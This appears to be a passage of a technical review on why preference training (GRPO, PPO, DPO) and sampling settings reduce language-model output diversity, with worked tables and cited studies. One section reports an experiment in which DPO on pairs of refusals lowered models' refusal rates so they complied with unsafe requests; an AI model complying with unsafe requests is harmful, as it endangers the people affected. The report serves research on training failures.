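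### Reward normalization in GRPO and PPO

The original form of GRPO also divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The table shows the effect on groups of three answers.

| Rewards | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 0.82 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| 0, 2, 4 (both margins doubled) | 1.63 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| 0, 1, 3 (one margin doubled) | 1.25 | −1.07, −0.27, 1.34 |
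| 0, 0.01, 0.02 (near-ties) | 0.008 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |

Doubling both margins does not change the advantages, so uniform inflation cancels out, but uneven inflation still changes them. The last row shows a different problem, in which GRPO treats answers of almost equal quality as if they differed as much as those in the first row. Even a perfectly calibrated reward model would not prevent this.

Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, point out that in groups of two, only the order of the rewards matters. They also work out where GRPO would settle if training converged and clipping, a limit on each update, had no effect. The resulting policy does not follow the exponential formula. It satisfies

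π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) / ( 1 − (A(y) − Ā)/β )

where A(y) is the response's expected advantage in a group drawn from the policy, and Ā is the average of A over the policy's responses. Suppose a prompt has two responses, the reference policy gives them equal probability, and the reward model always scores the more popular one higher. With β = 0.1, the preferred response ends up with these probabilities:

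| Preference | Analytic optimum | GRPO, groups of two |
|---|---|---|
| 51/49 | 60% | 95% |
| 80/20 | 99.9999% | 95% |

When people are almost evenly split between two answers, GRPO concentrates probability on the preferred one much more than the analytic optimum does. But even when people clearly prefer one answer, GRPO leaves the other 5% of the probability. Doubling the reward margins doesn't change GRPO's probabilities in either case. At β = 0.04, which Vojnovic and Yun give as the default in a widely used Hugging Face training library, the preferred answer's probability reaches 98%.

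Unlike GRPO, PPO, the usual algorithm in earlier RLHF work, does not compare answers within a group. If the implementation leaves rewards unnormalized, doubling them doubles the reward signal but leaves the KL penalty unchanged, as in the analytic formula. PPO-based RLHF usually subtracts the penalty from the reward before computing advantages. If an implementation then rescales the combined signal, it shrinks the reward and the penalty by the same factor, so the inflated margins still outweigh the penalty. GRPO, by contrast, keeps its penalty outside the normalization.

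Uniformly inflated margins are a plausible cause of diversity loss under PPO but not under standard GRPO, which removes the effect of reward scale by dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. Some versions of GRPO, including the one Park and colleagues analyze, omit this division, so reward scale can still affect the policy.

### Errors in the gradient of the KL penalty

The analytic optimum also assumes that training applies the KL penalty correctly. Developers have to estimate the divergence from sampled tokens, and Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, show that an accurate estimate of its value can still give a wrong gradient. They compare two common estimators for a sampled token, where ρ is its probability under the reference policy divided by its probability under the trained policy:

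- K1 = −log ρ
- K3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ

Both equal the KL divergence on average. Developers can subtract either one from the reward, where it acts as a fixed number, or add it to the training loss and differentiate it directly.

| Estimator and placement | Average gradient | Training in Shah and colleagues' experiments |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Zero | Often unstable |
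| K3 in the reward | Biased | Collapsed |
| K3 in the loss | Biased | Stable |

Putting the K1 estimator in the loss fails to penalize KL divergence because the gradient of log π, averaged over the policy's own samples, is zero when the probabilities sum to 1. The term adds noise but has no average effect at any β. A run with a reported β of 0.1 would in effect have no KL penalty, and an observer could wrongly blame the rewards for the resulting loss of diversity.

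GRPO puts the K3 estimator in the loss, so the gradient is that of a different divergence, one that averages over the reference policy's choices instead of the trained policy's. Vojnovic and Yun reach the same conclusion. This divergence grows very large when the trained policy nearly stops giving an answer that is common under the reference, which is why the less popular answer kept 5% in the example above.

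Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems. With Qwen at β = 0.05, using K1 in the reward outperformed using K3 in the loss by an average relative margin of 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions. Their results show that two runs with the same β can behave very differently, but they don't show which run would give more varied answers, because the study measured accuracy and stability rather than diversity.

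### Clipping can change entropy when rewards are random

PPO and GRPO often make several updates with the same batch of samples. To keep the policy from moving too far, they stop raising a token's probability once it exceeds (1 + ε_high) times its value at sampling, and stop lowering it once it falls below (1 − ε_low) times that value. With both limits at 0.2, a rare token can rise from 1% to just over 1.2% before they stop raising it. A token that starts at 90% never reaches the upper limit, because 1.2 times 90% is more than 100%.

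Park and colleagues analyze training with random rewards unrelated to the answers. To a first approximation, the unclipped part of the update leaves entropy unchanged on average. The upper clipping limit lowers entropy because it mostly stops rare tokens from gaining probability, while the lower limit raises entropy because it mostly stops them from losing it. These effects depend on a few tokens holding most of the probability at each position, as is typical in language models.

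Random rewards contain no consistent margin to inflate, so any entropy loss under them comes from the algorithm. Park and colleagues report that adjusting the two limits also controlled entropy in ordinary training on mathematics. However, their theory covers only token entropy and doesn't address variety of meaning.

### When the model cannot represent the ideal policy

Even a good optimizer could end far from the analytic optimum if the network cannot represent it. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) develops this argument for verifiable rewards of 1 and 0. At a very small β, the analytic optimum is almost exactly the reference policy with its wrong answers removed. The correct answers keep their original proportions relative to one another, so this optimum can be very diverse.

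Suppose the model cannot produce that policy, and training has to choose between two others, π and π′. If V is the share of correct answers, π′ achieves a higher value of the objective when

V(π′) − V(π) > β · ( KL(π′ ‖ π_ref) − KL(π ‖ π_ref) )

At a small β, a slight gain in accuracy can outweigh a large loss of diversity. In one of Dymetman's examples, three of five possible answers are correct. One policy is correct 93% of the time and keeps the correct answers in their original proportions. Another is correct 98% of the time but gives the same answer in 88% of samples. Their KL divergences from the reference are 0.44 and 1.22, so the second policy has the higher KL-regularized reward whenever β is below about 0.064.

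Narrow policies are also easier for a language model to represent, because a model that repeats one correct text only has to learn the right token at each position. Producing many correct texts in the right proportions requires the model to coordinate its choices across all positions.

Dymetman demonstrates this with sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, where a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. He restricts the policy so that its choice of the last token cannot depend on the first. The starting policy has an entropy of about 3.1, and the ideal one has about 2.0. The trained policies had these entropies:

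| β | Entropy | Probability of the most common sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 37% |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 63% |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 97% |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 99.6% |

The restricted model could have come much closer to the ideal policy. Its total variation distance from that policy (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) was about 0.67 at small β, while the best restricted policy Dymetman found was at 0.37.

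This toy model cannot use the one piece of information that determines the correct last token. Real language models can use all earlier tokens, and nobody has measured how far their best achievable policy is from the analytic optimum. Dymetman calls the argument a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee. The argument also doesn't rule out a role for reward scale. If correct answers earned 2 instead of 1, the narrower policy in the five-answer example would win at any β below 0.13, twice the earlier threshold.

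### Testing dynamics at a fixed ratio of margin to β

If the path of training determines diversity, changing the learning rate or the number of steps should change diversity even when the rewards, β and the reference policy stay the same. Starting from a different initial policy may change it too. If training instead reaches the analytic optimum, diversity should level off at the same value in all these runs.

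Dymetman ran a version of this second test. He removed the restriction from his toy model so that it could represent the ideal policy, but training from the reference policy still collapsed at small β. Much less diversity disappeared when he started from a policy already trained at a larger β.

Experiments on reward scale need to separate the speed of training from its final outcome. If researchers halve the rewards in one of two runs and stop both after the same number of steps, the model trained with smaller rewards may produce more diverse outputs only because it has changed less. To rule this out, they would have to continue both runs until diversity stops changing.

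## The case for likelihood displacement in DPO

DPO trains on a fixed set of preference pairs, so it avoids the sampling noise and reward normalization that can keep GRPO from reaching the analytic optimum. DPO can still miss that optimum because its loss leaves much of the policy undetermined. According to the likelihood displacement explanation, DPO lowers the probability of both responses in a training pair, including the preferred one, and the model becomes less varied if that probability moves to a few answers. This could explain only the diversity lost at the DPO stage, and that stage's share of the total decline varied widely among the models in the earlier comparisons of training stages.

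### What the DPO loss leaves open

For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the DPO loss is

−log σ( β · [ log( π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺) ) − log( π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻) ) ] )

The input to σ is the implicit margin, which depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Training can therefore increase the margin by making the preferred response more likely or the rejected one less likely, but also by making both less likely, as long as the log-probability of the rejected one falls more.

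Suppose the reference policy gives response A 40%, response B 40% and all other responses 20%, and the only training pair prefers A to B. The table shows two policies that both make A ten times as likely as B. At β = 0.1, both have an implicit margin of 0.23 and a loss of 0.58, down from 0.69. The last two columns give the entropy if the "others" are a single response or 20 equally likely ones.

| Policy | A | B | Others | Entropy, 1 other | Entropy, 20 others |
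|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 40% | 40% | 20% | 1.05 | 1.65 |
| A gains | 73% | 7% | 20% | 0.74 | 1.34 |
| A loses | 20% | 2% | 78% | 0.59 | 2.93 |

In the last row, A's probability has halved, yet the loss has improved exactly as much as in the row above. Entropy falls most if all the displaced probability goes to a single response, but rises far above the reference level if it is spread across 20 responses.

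Comparisons between A, B and the other responses would remove this freedom, because the probabilities must sum to 1. But a real dataset compares only a few of the vast number of possible responses to each prompt.

### Why preferred responses lose probability

Several groups noticed that preferred responses often became less likely during DPO. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement and showed that it can happen with a single prompt and one-token answers. The model had to say whether it agreed with a statement in the prompt. After a short round of SFT on the preferred token, the researchers ran DPO on one prompt and one pair of tokens. The table gives the largest drop in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

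| Model | Preferred / rejected | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes / No | 96% → 27% | Variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No / Never | 85% → 1% | Variants of "no" and "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes / No | 99% → 77% | Variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No / Never | 65% → 44% | Variants of "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes / No | 99% → 3% | Variants of "yes" |
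| Llama-3-8B | Sure / Yes | 98% → 39% | Variants of "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. For example, a shift from "Yes" to "yes" is benign and does not change the variety of meaning, while a shift from "No" to "Yes" is catastrophic because it reverses the answer.

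Their explanation starts with how a model scores tokens. The model turns the preceding text into a hidden vector, and each token's score, or logit, is the inner product of that vector with the token's own vector. The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and rescales them into probabilities. If training adjusts only the hidden vector, DPO moves it in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. This also raises the logit of any other token whose vector points in that direction.

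Suppose the vectors are (−1, 1) for "No", (−2, 0) for "Never" and (1, 1) for "Yes". Subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" gives (1, 1). Moving the hidden vector by that amount leaves the logit of "No" unchanged, lowers that of "Never" by 2 and raises that of "Yes" by 2. A model that started at 85% "No", 5% "Never" and 10% "Yes" ends at 53%, 0.4% and 46%. DPO has increased the probability of "No" relative to "Never", but its main effect is to make "Yes" more likely.

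For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score, CHES, from the model's hidden vectors. If H⁺ and H⁻ are the sums of the hidden vectors over all positions of the preferred and rejected responses, the score is

CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − |H⁺|²

They ranked the preference pairs in UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm by this score, then ran DPO separately on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. On UltraFeedback, preferred responses lost more probability in higher-scoring groups and gained probability in the lowest-scoring ones. Edit distance, which an earlier paper had suggested as a warning sign, did not predict displacement.

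Displacement can also change what a model does. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of responses sampled from the models themselves. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses in the pair were refusals, so training mostly taught the models to prefer one refusal over another. The probability that refusals lost went to answers that complied with the request. This is a serious alignment failure, but it is not a loss of diversity. Llama's replies may even have become more varied, because far fewer of them were refusals.

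### Gradient entanglement

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, describe the same problem in terms of gradients. Let g⁺ and g⁻ be the directions in parameter space that raise the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses fastest. A small DPO step moves the parameters along g⁺ − g⁻, so the two log-probabilities change by approximately

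preferred: C · ( |g⁺|² − g⁺·g⁻ )

rejected: C · ( g⁺·g⁻ − |g⁻|² )

C is the learning rate times β times σ(−implicit margin). The inner product g⁺·g⁻ appears in both lines, which is why Yuan and colleagues call the effect gradient entanglement. If |g⁺| = 1, |g⁻| = 2 and the inner product is 1.5, the log-probability of the preferred response falls by 0.5C and that of the rejected response falls by 2.5C, so the margin between them grows by 2C.

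The log-probabilities of preferred and rejected responses can also rise together. When Yuan and colleagues trained on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries, both tended to rise in Mistral 7B and fall in Llama-3 8B. They found that the rejected response often had the larger gradient, which makes it more likely that both will fall.

The size of the implicit margin affects only C, which multiplies both changes equally. At any given point in training, a smaller margin or a different β therefore changes how fast the probabilities move but cannot turn a fall in the preferred response's probability into a rise. The margin matters because it determines how long DPO keeps changing them.

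Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics Beyond Likelihood Displacement*, extend the analysis to losses that give the two responses different weights. Let w be the weight on raising the preferred response divided by the weight on lowering the rejected one. If the gradients have a positive cosine similarity ρ and R = |g⁻|/|g⁺|, the preferred response holds or gains while the rejected one holds or falls when

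ρR ≤ w ≤ R/ρ

In the example above, ρ is 0.75 and R is 2, so w has to lie between 1.5 and 2.67. DPO always has w = 1, which is too low. Other losses weight the two responses separately. Chen and colleagues compared one of these, DIL-BCE, with DPO on Mistral-7B. Both losses widened the margin, but the likelihoods of the two responses fell together less under DIL-BCE than under DPO. A growing margin therefore does not by itself make the preferred response less likely.

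### The squeezing effect

Displacement means that the preferred response loses probability. That probability could go to any other response, so displacement alone predicts neither higher nor lower entropy. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, also claim that most of it goes to whatever the model was already most likely to produce. This is called the squeezing effect, and it directly predicts a narrower policy.

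The effect follows from the softmax function. Suppose a training step pushes down token u, and each token's logit can change independently. The derivative of log p_u is 1 − p_u with respect to u's own logit and −p_i with respect to the logit of any other token i. A step of size η against u therefore

- lowers u's logit by η(1 − p_u), and
- raises every other token's logit by ηp_i, in proportion to that token's own probability.

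The most likely of the other tokens therefore gets the largest logit increase. After the softmax, less likely tokens can lose probability even though their logits rose. The table shows this effect for four tokens with η = 1.

| Step | A | B | C | D | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 25% | 14% | 1% | 0.97 |
| Push down D once | 69% | 20% | 10% | 0.2% | 0.83 |
| Push down D five times | 98% | 2% | 0.7% | Under 0.001% | 0.12 |
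| Push down B once | 79% | 9% | 12% | 0.7% | 0.68 |
| Push down A once | 45% | 36% | 18% | 1.1% | 1.09 |

Pushing down D, which had a probability of only 1%, raises A's probability by 9 percentage points in one step, nearly all of them taken from B and C. The push does not weaken as D's probability approaches zero, because 1 − p_u stays close to 1. Pushing down B lowers entropy more in one step than pushing down D does, but largely because B itself loses probability. Pushing down A makes the distribution more even.

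This may explain why the source of the rejected responses matters. If the current policy wrote them, they are more likely to resemble its common answers, and lowering their probability does less harm. Pairs from other models or people often contain responses that the policy would rarely produce. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which covers models that take images as well as text, attributes squeezing to such "easy negatives", whose gradients can stay disproportionately large even when the loss on the pair is small.

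However, DPO also pushes the preferred response up, and this can cancel the squeezing. Suppose a pair differs in a single token, with C preferred to D in the same context. The terms in p_i then cancel, so only the logits of C and D change. C becomes more likely, D becomes less likely, and the ratio of A's probability to B's stays the same. In longer responses, squeezing has to come mainly from the text after the two responses diverge, where DPO pushes down each rejected token without pushing up an alternative in the same context. The network's shared parameters can then spread the effect to other contexts. Ren and Sutherland prove the squeezing effect only for a simple logistic model in which a response is pushed down and nothing is pushed up, and they caution that the effect is more complicated in real DPO. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference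 Optimization* (2026) relies on the same simplified model.

### Evidence of squeezing in language models

Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs from Anthropic-HH or UltraFeedback. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, rephrasings of both, and several other kinds of text. During DPO, every kind of response they tracked became less likely.

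To find the missing probability, they added up the log-probability of the most likely next token at every position in each preferred response. This sum rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs, or passes through the data. The log-probability of the preferred responses themselves had risen more slowly during SFT, from −130 to −90.

That is good evidence that the next-token distributions became more peaked, as squeezing predicts. It is weaker evidence about the variety of the models' own answers, because the contexts came from the dataset's preferred responses and the models might rarely write such text themselves. Training also lasted eight epochs, which is long, and squeezing could be much weaker after only one.

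Ren and Sutherland suggest that squeezing could explain why some models keep repeating the same phrases. In *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) lists such repetition and template-like answers as a form of mode collapse, which he says is most common when preference training is too aggressive or the data lacks diversity. But a model can repeat itself within each answer and still give different answers to the same prompt, so repetition is weak evidence of low per-prompt diversity.

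### Displacement and diversity in the same runs

Few studies have measured both displacement and diversity in the same training runs. The clearest example is *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, in which Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) trained Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using DPO and two related losses, IPO and a hinge loss. IPO replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared loss that has a fixed difference in log-ratios as its target. The hinge loss falls to zero once the difference is large enough. They tried six settings of each loss and trained for at most one epoch.

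Within each method, models that gave preferred responses a lower likelihood tended to produce more distinct word sequences, even after an adjustment for length. If displacement reduced diversity, one would expect the opposite. But Shi and colleagues counted word sequences across answers to different prompts, so a model could score well on this measure and still answer each prompt the same way every time.

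Shi and colleagues used the entropy of the ten most likely next tokens as a proxy for per-prompt diversity. Under DPO and IPO, this entropy rose and then fell, while the number of distinct word sequences kept growing. The entropy often began to fall when the answers started to get worse, as judged by a reward model. Shi and colleagues suggest that the tokens of the preferred responses first lost probability, which brought them closer to the alternatives and evened out the distribution, and then lost so much that other tokens became dominant. Under the hinge loss, the entropy kept rising and the total probability of the ten most likely tokens fell, so sampling became more random.

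These results fit a two-phase account in which displacement first spreads probability out and squeezing may later concentrate it. They also show that the effect depends on the loss. The researchers did not sample several answers to each prompt, so the results do not show whether either phase changes the range of meanings across those answers. Liu found that Zephyr's token entropy fell by about a quarter during DPO, which fits squeezing but fits accurate preferences with a small β equally well.

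### Implicit margins and inflated margins

In RLHF, the reward model's margins exist before the policy changes, so they could cause the change. DPO's implicit margin measures how much the policy has already changed. For example, an implicit margin of 1.39 at β = 0.1 means that training has multiplied the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by about a million. If the two responses started out equally likely, saying that a large implicit margin sharpened the policy's choice between them only restates the definition. In general, though, the final odds also depend on the starting odds. If the reference policy favored the rejected response by a million to one, the same margin would leave the two about equally likely.

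The definition covers only the training pairs, and the policy may almost never produce either response in a pair. Before SFT, the preferred responses in Ren and Sutherland's experiment had an average log-probability of about −130, or a probability near 10⁻⁵⁶. Making such a response a million times more likely would have no direct effect on any sample of realistic size. If DPO makes the model's answers less varied, it must do so through how the model generalizes from the pairs, which the implicit margins on those pairs do not measure.

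Inflation can still contribute by making DPO push on a pair for longer. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that DPO makes a response more likely when its true win rate is higher than the one the policy implies. Training on accurate vote shares would therefore end the push once the margin is accurate. With only one label per pair, DPO keeps pushing at that margin, at 40% of its initial strength for a pair on which voters split 80/20.

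In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues used a reward model to choose between two refusals, but they report similar results when they chose at random. A random choice expresses no preference, so the accurate margin for those pairs is zero, and a loss that used the true 50/50 rate would initially have left the policy unchanged. Training only on pairs of this type was also enough to lower the refusal rate. Inflated margins on near-ties therefore seem to have caused much of the displacement in this case, though the outcome was compliance with unsafe requests, not a measured loss of diversity.

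Accurate margins can also cause displacement. When β is small, even an accurate margin requires a large change in the odds, and both responses can easily lose probability as the odds change. Whether inflation adds much to this depends on how far training gets before it stops.

### Remedies and their effect on diversity

Most proposed remedies try to keep preferred responses likely, and their developers have mainly tested them for quality or safety. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of preference pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. This filtering prevented the drop in refusals and raised the refusal rate more than adding an SFT term to the loss did. Since most high-scoring pairs contained two refusals or two non-refusals, it also removed many near-ties, where inflation is most damaging.

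The SFT term, which rewards the model for giving the preferred response a high probability, is the only remedy with a reported link to diversity. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, runs in which this term kept preferred responses more likely also tended to produce fewer distinct word sequences, so preventing displacement can reduce at least one kind of diversity. When the term barely changed the likelihood, it also had little effect on the model's performance.

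Ren and Sutherland trained on both preferred and rejected responses during SFT, so the rejected ones were no longer unlikely when DPO began. The most likely tokens then gained probability more slowly, as the squeezing account predicts. After four epochs of DPO, ChatGPT preferred the resulting model's answers to the standard model's in 69% of comparisons, and Claude did in 60%. Sampling several answers per prompt would show whether the weaker squeezing also preserved variety.

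*DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the rejected response's implicit reward by a factor below 1, so that DPO lowers that response's probability less. In 71.4% of UltraFeedback test pairs, the two responses' gradients had a positive inner product, and for such pairs a weaker push against the rejected response leaves the preferred one more likely. The method made preferred responses more likely and improved scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality, but it also shrank the reward margin. If it did restore diversity, that result would not show whether the smaller margin or the reduced displacement was responsible.

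Other methods change the loss or its gradients. SquaredPO, from *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), consistently reduced displacement with a Llama model on TL;DR and a small Qwen model on UltraFeedback. It did slightly better than DPO on coding, worse on science and mathematics, and about the same elsewhere. Chen and colleagues rebalance the two gradients during training to bring w into the required range. They call this reward calibration, but it does not match margins to how often people prefer each response, so it would not correct inflation in the sense used here.

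Removing the push against rejected responses would prevent squeezing, but it might also make DPO less useful. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates the two halves of the DPO update and finds that the push against rejected responses restrains the push toward preferred ones early in training. It suggests that this restraint may help DPO generalize better than SFT.

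## How much sampling settings contribute

The explanations so far concern the probabilities a model learns. But researchers measure diversity on samples, which also depend on the temperature, any rule for discarding unlikely tokens, and the format of the prompt. These settings can make an aligned model look less varied without any change in its weights, and they can exaggerate a real difference between two models.

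### Temperature and truncation in a single choice

Sampling at temperature T raises every next-token probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the next token decides between two answers with probabilities of 80% and 20%. At T = 0.6, the 4-to-1 odds become 4^(1/0.6), or about 10 to 1, and the more common answer appears 91% of the time. If the reference model gives both answers equal probability and β = 1, inflating the reward margin from 1.39 to 2.31 would have the same effect, and sampling at T = 2 would exactly undo a doubled margin.

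*When are likely answers right?* (2026) defines top-p sampling as keeping the smallest set of tokens whose total probability exceeds a threshold p and discarding the rest. If the leading option has more than 95% of the probability, top-p 0.95 keeps only that option, and the alternative never appears, however many samples are drawn. Applying a low temperature first makes this more likely. At T = 0.6, an 86/14 split becomes 95.4/4.6, so top-p 0.95 removes an answer that the model would otherwise have given about one time in seven.

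The table shows the leading answer's probability, with the entropy in brackets, for a base model that splits 60/40 and two aligned models.

| Settings | Base, 60/40 | Aligned, accurate margin | Aligned, doubled margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 60% (0.67) | 80% (0.50) | 94% (0.22) |
| T = 0.6 | 66% (0.64) | 91% (0.30) | 99% (0.05) |
| T = 0.6, top-p 0.95 | 66% (0.64) | 91% (0.30) | 100% (0) |

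Using the same sampling settings for every model doesn't remove the settings' effect on the comparison. Lowering the temperature to 0.6 doubles the entropy gap between the base model and the first aligned model, from 0.17 to 0.34 nats. At much lower temperatures the gap closes, because both models nearly always give their most likely answer. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every Olmo 3 checkpoint at 0.6, so the losses they measured could differ from those at a temperature of 1.

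Truncation can also magnify the effect of inflated margins. The model with the doubled margin still occasionally gives the less popular answer at T = 1, but it never does with the settings in the last row.

Using different settings for each model would be worse. Two identical copies of the 80/20 model, sampled at T = 1 and T = 0.6, would have measured entropies of 0.50 and 0.30. A researcher who mistook them for a base model and an aligned one would report a 39% loss of entropy that training did not cause.

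### Token-level temperature and whole responses

For a single choice, raising the temperature raises entropy unless the options are already equally likely. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove a general version of this result but caution that it may not hold for language models, which make many choices in a row.

*A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two ways to apply a temperature. The usual way adjusts each next-token distribution separately. A global temperature raises the probability of each whole response to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so they sum to 1. This multiplies every difference in log-probability between responses by 1/T, but sampling exactly from the resulting distribution is generally impractical for a language model.

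The two methods differ because a token's probability under a global temperature also depends on what can follow it. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) gives the formula. After the text so far, h, the probability of next token v is proportional to

p(v | h)^(1/T) · H(v), where H(v) = Σ p(u | h, v)^(1/T)

The sum runs over all continuations u. Token-level temperature leaves out H(v), so the two methods agree only if H(v) is the same for every possible next token.

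Suppose a model, when asked for a poem, gives a fixed refusal 10% of the time and one of 100 equally likely poems the rest of the time. Its first token determines whether it refuses or writes a poem.

| T | Refusals, token-level | Entropy, token-level | Refusals, global | Entropy, global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 4.61 | 55% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 10% | 4.47 | 10% | 4.47 |
| 2 | 25% | 4.02 | 3% | 4.60 |

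Raising the token-level temperature makes this model less varied, because it increases the probability of the refusal, which has only one continuation. Raising a global temperature has the opposite effect. At T = 2, H is 10 for the poems and 1 for the refusal, so the poems become more likely.

*Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020) proves that using a different temperature at each position would not always solve the problem. If the model refused exactly half the time, the first token would be a 50/50 choice, and no token-level temperature could change that. But a global temperature of 2 would raise the share of poems to 91%.

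This matters for the inflation hypothesis because reward margins act on whole responses. If all responses are equally likely under the reference policy, doubling every margin is the same as sampling at a global temperature of 0.5. The typicality bias described earlier also acts like a lower global temperature. Raising the ordinary per-token temperature may not reverse either effect, even when it would do so for a single token.

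### Models asked to sample from a stated distribution

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* tested GPT-4o by giving it target distributions and asking for one draw per call. Each target was tested with 200 calls at T = 1 and no truncation, so the sampling settings did not reduce the variety. Asked to choose evenly among the numbers 1 to 5, the model gave the same number in 94% of calls. It answered 42 in 78% of calls when asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100.

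For four uneven or restricted targets, they also measured the gap in log-probability between the two most likely options. The last two columns show these gaps as odds.

| Target | Gap in nats | Odds at T = 1 | Odds at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/30/20 | 3.75 | 43 to 1 | 6.5 to 1 |
| 50/50 between 1 and 5, never 2, 3 or 4 | 9.21 | 10,000 to 1 | 100 to 1 |
| 70/30 | 14.75 | 2.5 million to 1 | 1,600 to 1 |
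| 40/30/15/10/5 | Over 16 | Over 8 million to 1 | Over 2,900 to 1 |

The provider allows temperatures up to 2. Even at 2, a gap of 14 nats leaves odds of e⁷, or about 1,100 to 1, and matching the 70/30 target would take a temperature of about 17. Decoding therefore cannot be the main reason for the narrow output on the last two targets. Changing the temperature could have a visible effect on the first target, where the gap is much smaller.

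These gaps probably overstate how narrow the model is in ordinary use. Without the instruction to follow a 70/30 split, the gap was 6.5 nats, less than half as large. When the researchers swapped the two percentages, the model gave the other option every time. It may have treated the request as a question about which option was more likely. Newer models also vary. GPT-5.4 gave its most common number in 46% of calls when the target was an even split across 1 to 5, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 every time when asked for a number from 1 to 100.

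The study also tested sampling settings by having GPT-4o answer real survey questions in the role of 100 different people and comparing its answers with those of actual respondents. The comparison used total variation distance, where 0 is a perfect match. On 13 questions, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 reduced the distance by only 0.016, from 0.479 to 0.463. Changing top-p between 0.5 and 1 made even less difference. Varying the prompt had a much larger effect than either setting, with changes to the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the role description reducing the distance by 0.106.

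Asking for several draws at once had an even larger effect on the artificial targets. The average distance from the target fell from 0.52 with one draw per call to 0.03 when each call asked for a list of 20. However, the lists had nearly the same order every time, so the model seems to have constructed a suitable list instead of making 20 independent draws.

### Chat templates

A chat template wraps an instruction in markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's. Base models usually receive plain text, so when researchers compare one with an aligned model, the prompt format often differs as well as the weights.

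*The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of the template by giving five instruction-tuned models the same instructions with and without it. The tests covered nine tasks at T = 1 and top-p 0.9, and the bare instruction gave more diverse output in 41 of the 45 comparisons. On ROCStory, a story-completion task, removing the template raised the average embedding distance from 0.19 to 0.38 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 0.39 to 0.56 for Tulu-3-8B-SFT.

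The Tulu model had been through SFT but not preference training, so reward margins in its own training cannot explain the template's effect. Truncation may have enlarged the measured differences, since top-p 0.9 removes every alternative when one token has more than 90% of the probability. But Yun and colleagues also found lower token entropy with the template, so truncation is not the whole explanation.

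The models seem to respond to the dialogue format in general, not just to its special markers. Replacing the markers with meaningless symbols increased diversity only modestly, and with plain labels for the user and assistant, diversity was still well below its level with the bare instruction.

Yun and colleagues then fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama base model both with and without a template. The table shows story diversity on two tasks and scores on the GSM8K mathematics and IFEval instruction-following benchmarks.

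| Fine-tuning format | Sampling format | ROCStory | WritingPrompts | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | Benchmark default | Not reported | Not reported | 26% | 18% |
| Template | Template | 0.36 | 0.42 | 39% | 31% |
| Template | Bare | 0.47 | 0.55 | 24% | 16% |
| Bare | Bare | 0.40 | 0.53 | 44% | 31% |

Removing the template only when sampling made the stories most diverse, but both benchmark scores fell to about the base model's level. The bare prompt may have partly switched off what the model learned in fine-tuning. This fits Fortier and colleagues' finding that base models also converge on particular answers when a prompt puts them in the role of an assistant. Fine-tuning without a template kept the benchmark gains, but its effect on diversity was large on WritingPrompts and small on ROCStory.

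The template effect is therefore part of the effect of training. The same weights can produce a narrower or a broader range of responses, and the template makes the narrower range more likely. A comparison that gives only the aligned model a template measures the template effect together with any narrowing that remains under a bare prompt.

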